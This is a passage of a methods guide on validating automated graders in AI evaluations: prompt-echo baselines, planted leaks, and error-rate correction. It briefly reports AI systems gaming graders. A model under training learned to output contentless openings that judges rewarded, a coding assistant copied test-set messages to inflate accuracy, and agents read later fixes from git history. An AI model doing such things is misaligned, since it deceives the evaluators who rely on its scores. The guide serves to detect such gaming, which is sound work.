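Before running any model, the evaluator should calculate the echo baseline by submitting each prompt to the grader as its own answer. This takes almost no effort and shows which prompts earn the most credit when repeated, while there is still time to change them.

The next test is to submit a generic answer, such as an empty reply or a letter that says only that the property is in good condition. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. The tasks it passed were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-changeable ticket, and the grader counted an unchanged database as success. On another 2% of the airline tasks, the grader searched for text from the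 database, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

Zhu and colleagues built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from such problems. For graders that search for a substring, developers use it to check whether the grader handles negation such as "not", whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer, and whether the target is complex enough to prevent guessing. The checklist also calls for keeping agents away from the reference solutions and reporting baselines. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them determined success. Its string-matching questions don't cover whether the prompt already contains the answer, so an evaluator should add that check.

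Matched controls need the same screening as the test items. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models remember which files the official fixes in SWE-bench Verified changed. They paired 199 benchmark tasks with other bug fixes from the same projects and removed a pair if either bug report named a file that the fix had changed, which left 100 pairs. If they had screened only the benchmark's reports, some control reports would still have given away the answer, which would have hidden part of any real difference between the benchmark tasks and the controls.

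In the remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 named a correct file among its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the controls. The 95% interval for this difference runs from −3 to +23 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

The same researchers also tried a wrong-reference test, comparing each model's attempt to reproduce a fix with the fixes for other tasks in the same project, where any match must be a false positive. An evaluator at the letting agency could likewise compare each letter with the targets from other reports. Like the comparison with passages written for a different book, this test detects matches on stock phrases but not prompt echo.

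Planting known leaks tests whether the grader can detect real ones. The evaluator could insert target sentences into 100 letters, some with a changed word or unusual punctuation, and count how many the grader flags. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, used a phrase matcher that deletes punctuation without leaving a space. It would turn `city="Oban"` into "cityoban" and miss the name, so the study treats all its leakage rates as lower bounds. The study also reports that its scorer gave the same result in all 3,486 re-scorings. This is credible because the researchers planted a disagreement and confirmed that their method detected it.

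Planted leaks can test the prompts as well as the grader. Feng and Stiller trained models on secrets and recorded the output for each of 4,096 prompts per secret. In 30 combinations of secret and model, at least one prompt produced a leak. An auditor who tried a random 256 of the prompts would have found no leak in about 41% of those combinations.

People should then label a sample of the outputs without knowing the program's grades. Most echo errors occur where the prompt and target overlap, so the sample should include more of those outputs, and the evaluator has to correct for this when calculating the error rate. Suppose people label 150 of the 300 letters with high overlap and find 20 wrong grades, then label 70 of the other 700 and find two. Each labeled letter in the first group represents two letters and each in the second represents ten, so the better estimate of the error rate is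 (20 × 2 + 2 × 10) / 1,000, or 6%. Dividing 22 by 220 gives 10%, because letters with high overlap make up more of the sample than of the full set.

Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, used a similar mixture to check a language model's grades on a test of chatbots' long-term memory. Two people graded 100 randomly chosen answers, plus others that the model had left unresolved or that could affect the study's main result. Their settled grades matched the model's in 92 of 99 clear cases from the random sample, but in only 14 of 21 from the additional answers.

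One question accounted for five of the disagreements. Each time, the model said it had found nothing relevant, then gave general advice that happened to contain the reference answer. The automated grader accepted these replies, and both people rejected them. A substring grader would have made the same mistake.

Varying the threshold shows how much a result depends on an arbitrary choice. The table does this for the agency's test.

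| Minimum matching run | Letters flagged | Controls flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 240 | 205 | 35 |
| 8 words | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 12 words | 48 | 12 | 36 |
| 16 words | 31 | 6 | 25 |

The raw count falls from 240 to 31, while the difference from the controls stays between 25 and 40. At five words, that difference could still be due to chance because both counts are large and vary a lot between samples, but at twelve words chance is very unlikely to explain it.

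A stricter rule can also make a grader less accurate. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) tests whether models obey instructions hidden in the text they process. The grader searches each answer for a "witness", a word that should appear only if the model obeyed. It originally counted a witness even inside other words, and "pen" occurs inside "open mic night", as "cat" does inside "indicates". This rule fired on 2.6% of items that contained no hidden instruction. Requiring whole words cut that to 0.8% but lost more correct detections than false ones. The researchers recommend choosing witnesses longer than about five characters, which avoids the problem without a stricter rule.

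The evaluator should publish the raw and corrected scores with the prompts, outputs and references. The agency, for example, should report the 10%, the control's 6% and the threshold, so that a reader who prefers another correction can apply it. Private reports can't be published in full, but publishing the lengths of the matches and their overlap with the notes can still be useful.

### How grader errors change a rate

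The results of these tests can also correct the rate itself. *Sensitivity* is the share of real leaks that the grader flags. *Specificity* is the share of outputs without a leak that it correctly leaves unflagged, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. The grader flags some real leaks and some other outputs, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

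true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and traces it to Rogan and Gladen in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it when language models grade other models, and estimating both error rates from a separate set of outputs whose correct grades are known.

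The agency's grader flagged 95 of 100 planted leaks, so its sensitivity is 0.95. It flagged 60 of 1,000 controls, so its specificity is 0.94. With an observed rate of 10%, the corrected estimate is (0.10 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.94 − 1), which is 0.04 / 0.89, or about 4.5%. Because the samples are this small, the 95% interval is wide, at roughly 1.9% to 7.1%.

The next table keeps the observed rate at 10% and changes the error rates slightly.

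| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 4.5% |
| 0.85 | 0.94 | 5.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 6.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 2.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0% |

Specificity matters far more than sensitivity here because over 95% of the letters contain no leak, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. An evaluator with limited time should collect more controls before planting more leaks.

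The error rates have to be measured on outputs like those in the test. Suppose the evaluator had measured a specificity of 0.99 using notes that contained none of the target's words. The formula would then give (0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1), or 9.6%, more than twice the true rate. The error comes from the 0.99, which was measured without prompt echo. Sensitivity has the same problem if every planted leak is an exact copy but the real ones contain small changes.

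An evaluator can't simply reuse grader error rates measured on another model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reuse assumes the grader makes errors at the same rates for every model. Prompt echo can easily violate that assumption, since a model that copies more from its prompt will cause more false alarms even if the grader and prompts stay the same.

The formula also becomes unstable when the grader is poor. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, the denominator is 0.10, so a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the estimate by ten. A negative estimate suggests that the error rates came from different kinds of outputs, although chance can also produce one. The agency's estimate would have been −2.4% if its specificity had been 0.88.

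A grader can agree closely with people and still produce the wrong rate. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), which tests whether models can find small details in crowded images, people checked 1,800 automatic grades and agreed with 96.44% of them. Automatic grading put accuracy at 47.28%, but the human check put it at 44.06%. The errors did not cancel out, because the published counts imply that the grader marked 61 wrong answers right and only three right answers wrong. This gives a sensitivity of 0.996 and a specificity of 0.94, the same specificity as in the agency's test.

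A low rate can be equally misleading if the grader misses many failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model judge that checked agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure. The paper argues that, without independent human checks, a near-zero rate from such a judge gives no information about the true rate. With those checks, a rate of zero can be used to estimate an upper limit. If a judge flags none of 1,000 outputs, its true flagging rate is probably below 0.3%. If it also catches only a fifth of failures, a sensitivity of 0.2, the failure rate is probably below 1.5%. This calculation requires the sensitivity and the flagging rate to be measured in the same unit. The study measured sensitivity by type of failure and the flagging rate by turn of conversation, so it presents its corrected figures as rough illustrations.

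### Validation in practice

*Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) describes in unusual detail how it tested a rule-based grader. The study used 60 problems from BioMysteryBench, in which an agent analyses biological data and submits a short answer. Kassis wrote 313 test fixtures (made-up answers whose correct grades are known) covering all 60 problems. The fixtures exposed two bugs. In one problem, the grader changed the format of sample names before comparing them, so it could not recognize the right answer. In another, it accepted "LINE-2" when the answer was "LINE". Fixing both bugs changed the study's main result from −9.4 to −10.0 percentage points.

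Kassis also wrote 32 adversarial answers that the grader should reject, including negated answers ("not X") and hedged ones ("X or Y"). The standard rules rejected only 16 of them. Adding rules against negation, hedging and answers longer than 15 words raised this to 31. The stricter rules still accepted 16 of 17 correct test answers, and the standard rules had also rejected the remaining one.

The stricter rules changed no scores on the real answers, so the one model in the study had not benefited from the grader's serious weakness. Another model might, especially if its training rewarded it for passing this grader. The types of adversarial answer that Kassis lists don't include text copied from the question, so the tests provide little evidence about prompt echo.

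Checking an agent's final answer can't show where the agent found it, so CAISI reviews transcripts, which record everything the agent did. Language models read the transcripts first because people would take too long. CAISI started with "overzealous" model reviewers that flagged, for example, every internet search. People then checked the flags, and CAISI refined the reviewers' instructions to remove false alarms. Starting with too many flags makes sense because people can correct a false flag but will probably never read a transcript that no reviewer flagged.

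The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution, told them whether the agent had succeeded, and included examples of what to flag and what to ignore. CAISI also combines the judgements of several reviewers, which reduces the effect of one reviewer's mistake. Clearer rules in the agents' instructions helped too, since a reviewer can't consistently identify cheating if the agents were never told what was forbidden. Transcript review works well for finding text that an agent copied from a file or web page, but if a model recalls the solution from its training, the transcript may contain no sign of it.

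Another proposal is to score the same work with two graders, one easy to game and one more robust. Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to improve a spam filter by adding examples to the filter's prompt, and the assistant copies messages from the test set. The filter's accuracy on that test set rises from 75% to 95%, but its accuracy on new messages rises only from 74% to 78%. The gap between the two scores grows from 1 point to 17, which suggests that most of the apparent improvement came from the copied messages. The method works only if the second grader is more robust. If the assistant could also read the new messages, both scores would rise together and the gap would disappear.

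### Using a language model as the judge

A language model acting as a judge may fail to recognize an empty restatement, even when it reads the question and the reference along with the answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges often accept answers with no content. They noticed the problem when a model they were training began to write only openings such as "Solution", because the judge kept rewarding them. They then tested ten such responses, including a colon, a blank space and "Thought process:", on five sets of questions.

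Averaged over all responses and question sets, GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. The open models Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B accepted 66.8% and 80.6%. A grader that checks whether the response contains the reference answer would almost always reject a response consisting only of a colon.

Qwen2.5-72B agreed almost perfectly with human graders on ordinary answers (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so an evaluator who measured its error rates only on those answers would have missed the problem. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority of five votes did not reliably help, and raised the average false-positive rate of a smaller Qwen judge from 12.6% to 40.4%.

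Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped much more. The table gives the average false-positive rates for Qwen2.5-72B.

| Questions | Judge reads the question | Question removed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH (school mathematics) | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR (facts and common sense) | 51.4% | 4.9% |
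| NaturalReasoning (open-ended questions) | 62.3% | 50.1% |

Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question when grading mathematics, but warn that judges often need it for general reasoning. They also trained new judges on 20,000 contentless openings labelled as wrong. These judges accepted almost none of the ten responses, which were not in the training data.

More recent work suggests that questions can also lead judges to penalize correct answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge checked answers for invented facts without access to the source text. It wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it read the question, and 20% when it read only the answer. The researchers suspect that the question led the judge to form its own answer and mark down any that differed, but the two prompts were also worded differently.

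For prompt echo, removing the question prevents the judge from telling which words the answer copied from it. An alternative is to keep the question and add a rule. *MRMMIA* (2026), which studies whether an attacker can find out what a chatbot has stored in its memory, gives its judge this one: "Do not give credit for facts that appear only in the question." The rule is sensible, but a judge may not follow it. The evaluator can check by submitting the question itself as the answer, the same echo baseline that works for a string-match grader.

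A safer design is to give the two tasks to different graders. A program can mark every word that the prompt and output share, and the language model can then judge whether the remaining words support the claim. The evaluator would still have to validate the combined grader with controls and human labels.

### Re-scoring published results

No systematic survey appears to have re-scored published results with prompt echo excluded. Cooper and colleagues come closest. They reviewed several recent memorization claims, checking for missing controls and for prompts that supply the target. They also tested new examples for some of these claims, but did not re-score results across the field.

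*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to find tasks with many kinds of fault, then recalculated the rankings on five benchmarks without those tasks. Some models changed places, but the audit did not separate prompt echo from other faults, so its results don't show how much prompt echo contributed.

Yang and colleagues audited nine configurations of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on public benchmarks. They checked whether the software could have put reference answers or other hidden test information into prompts, examples or the grader's inputs. They confirmed leaks in four configurations and could not completely rule them out in the other five. They did not estimate how much the leaks raised the scores.

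Re-scoring old results needs no new model runs if the original researchers published their prompts and outputs. Public logs made such a check possible for SWE-bench. According to CAISI, after users discovered that agents could read later fixes in a project's git history, they reviewed the logs to assess how this had affected the leaderboard.
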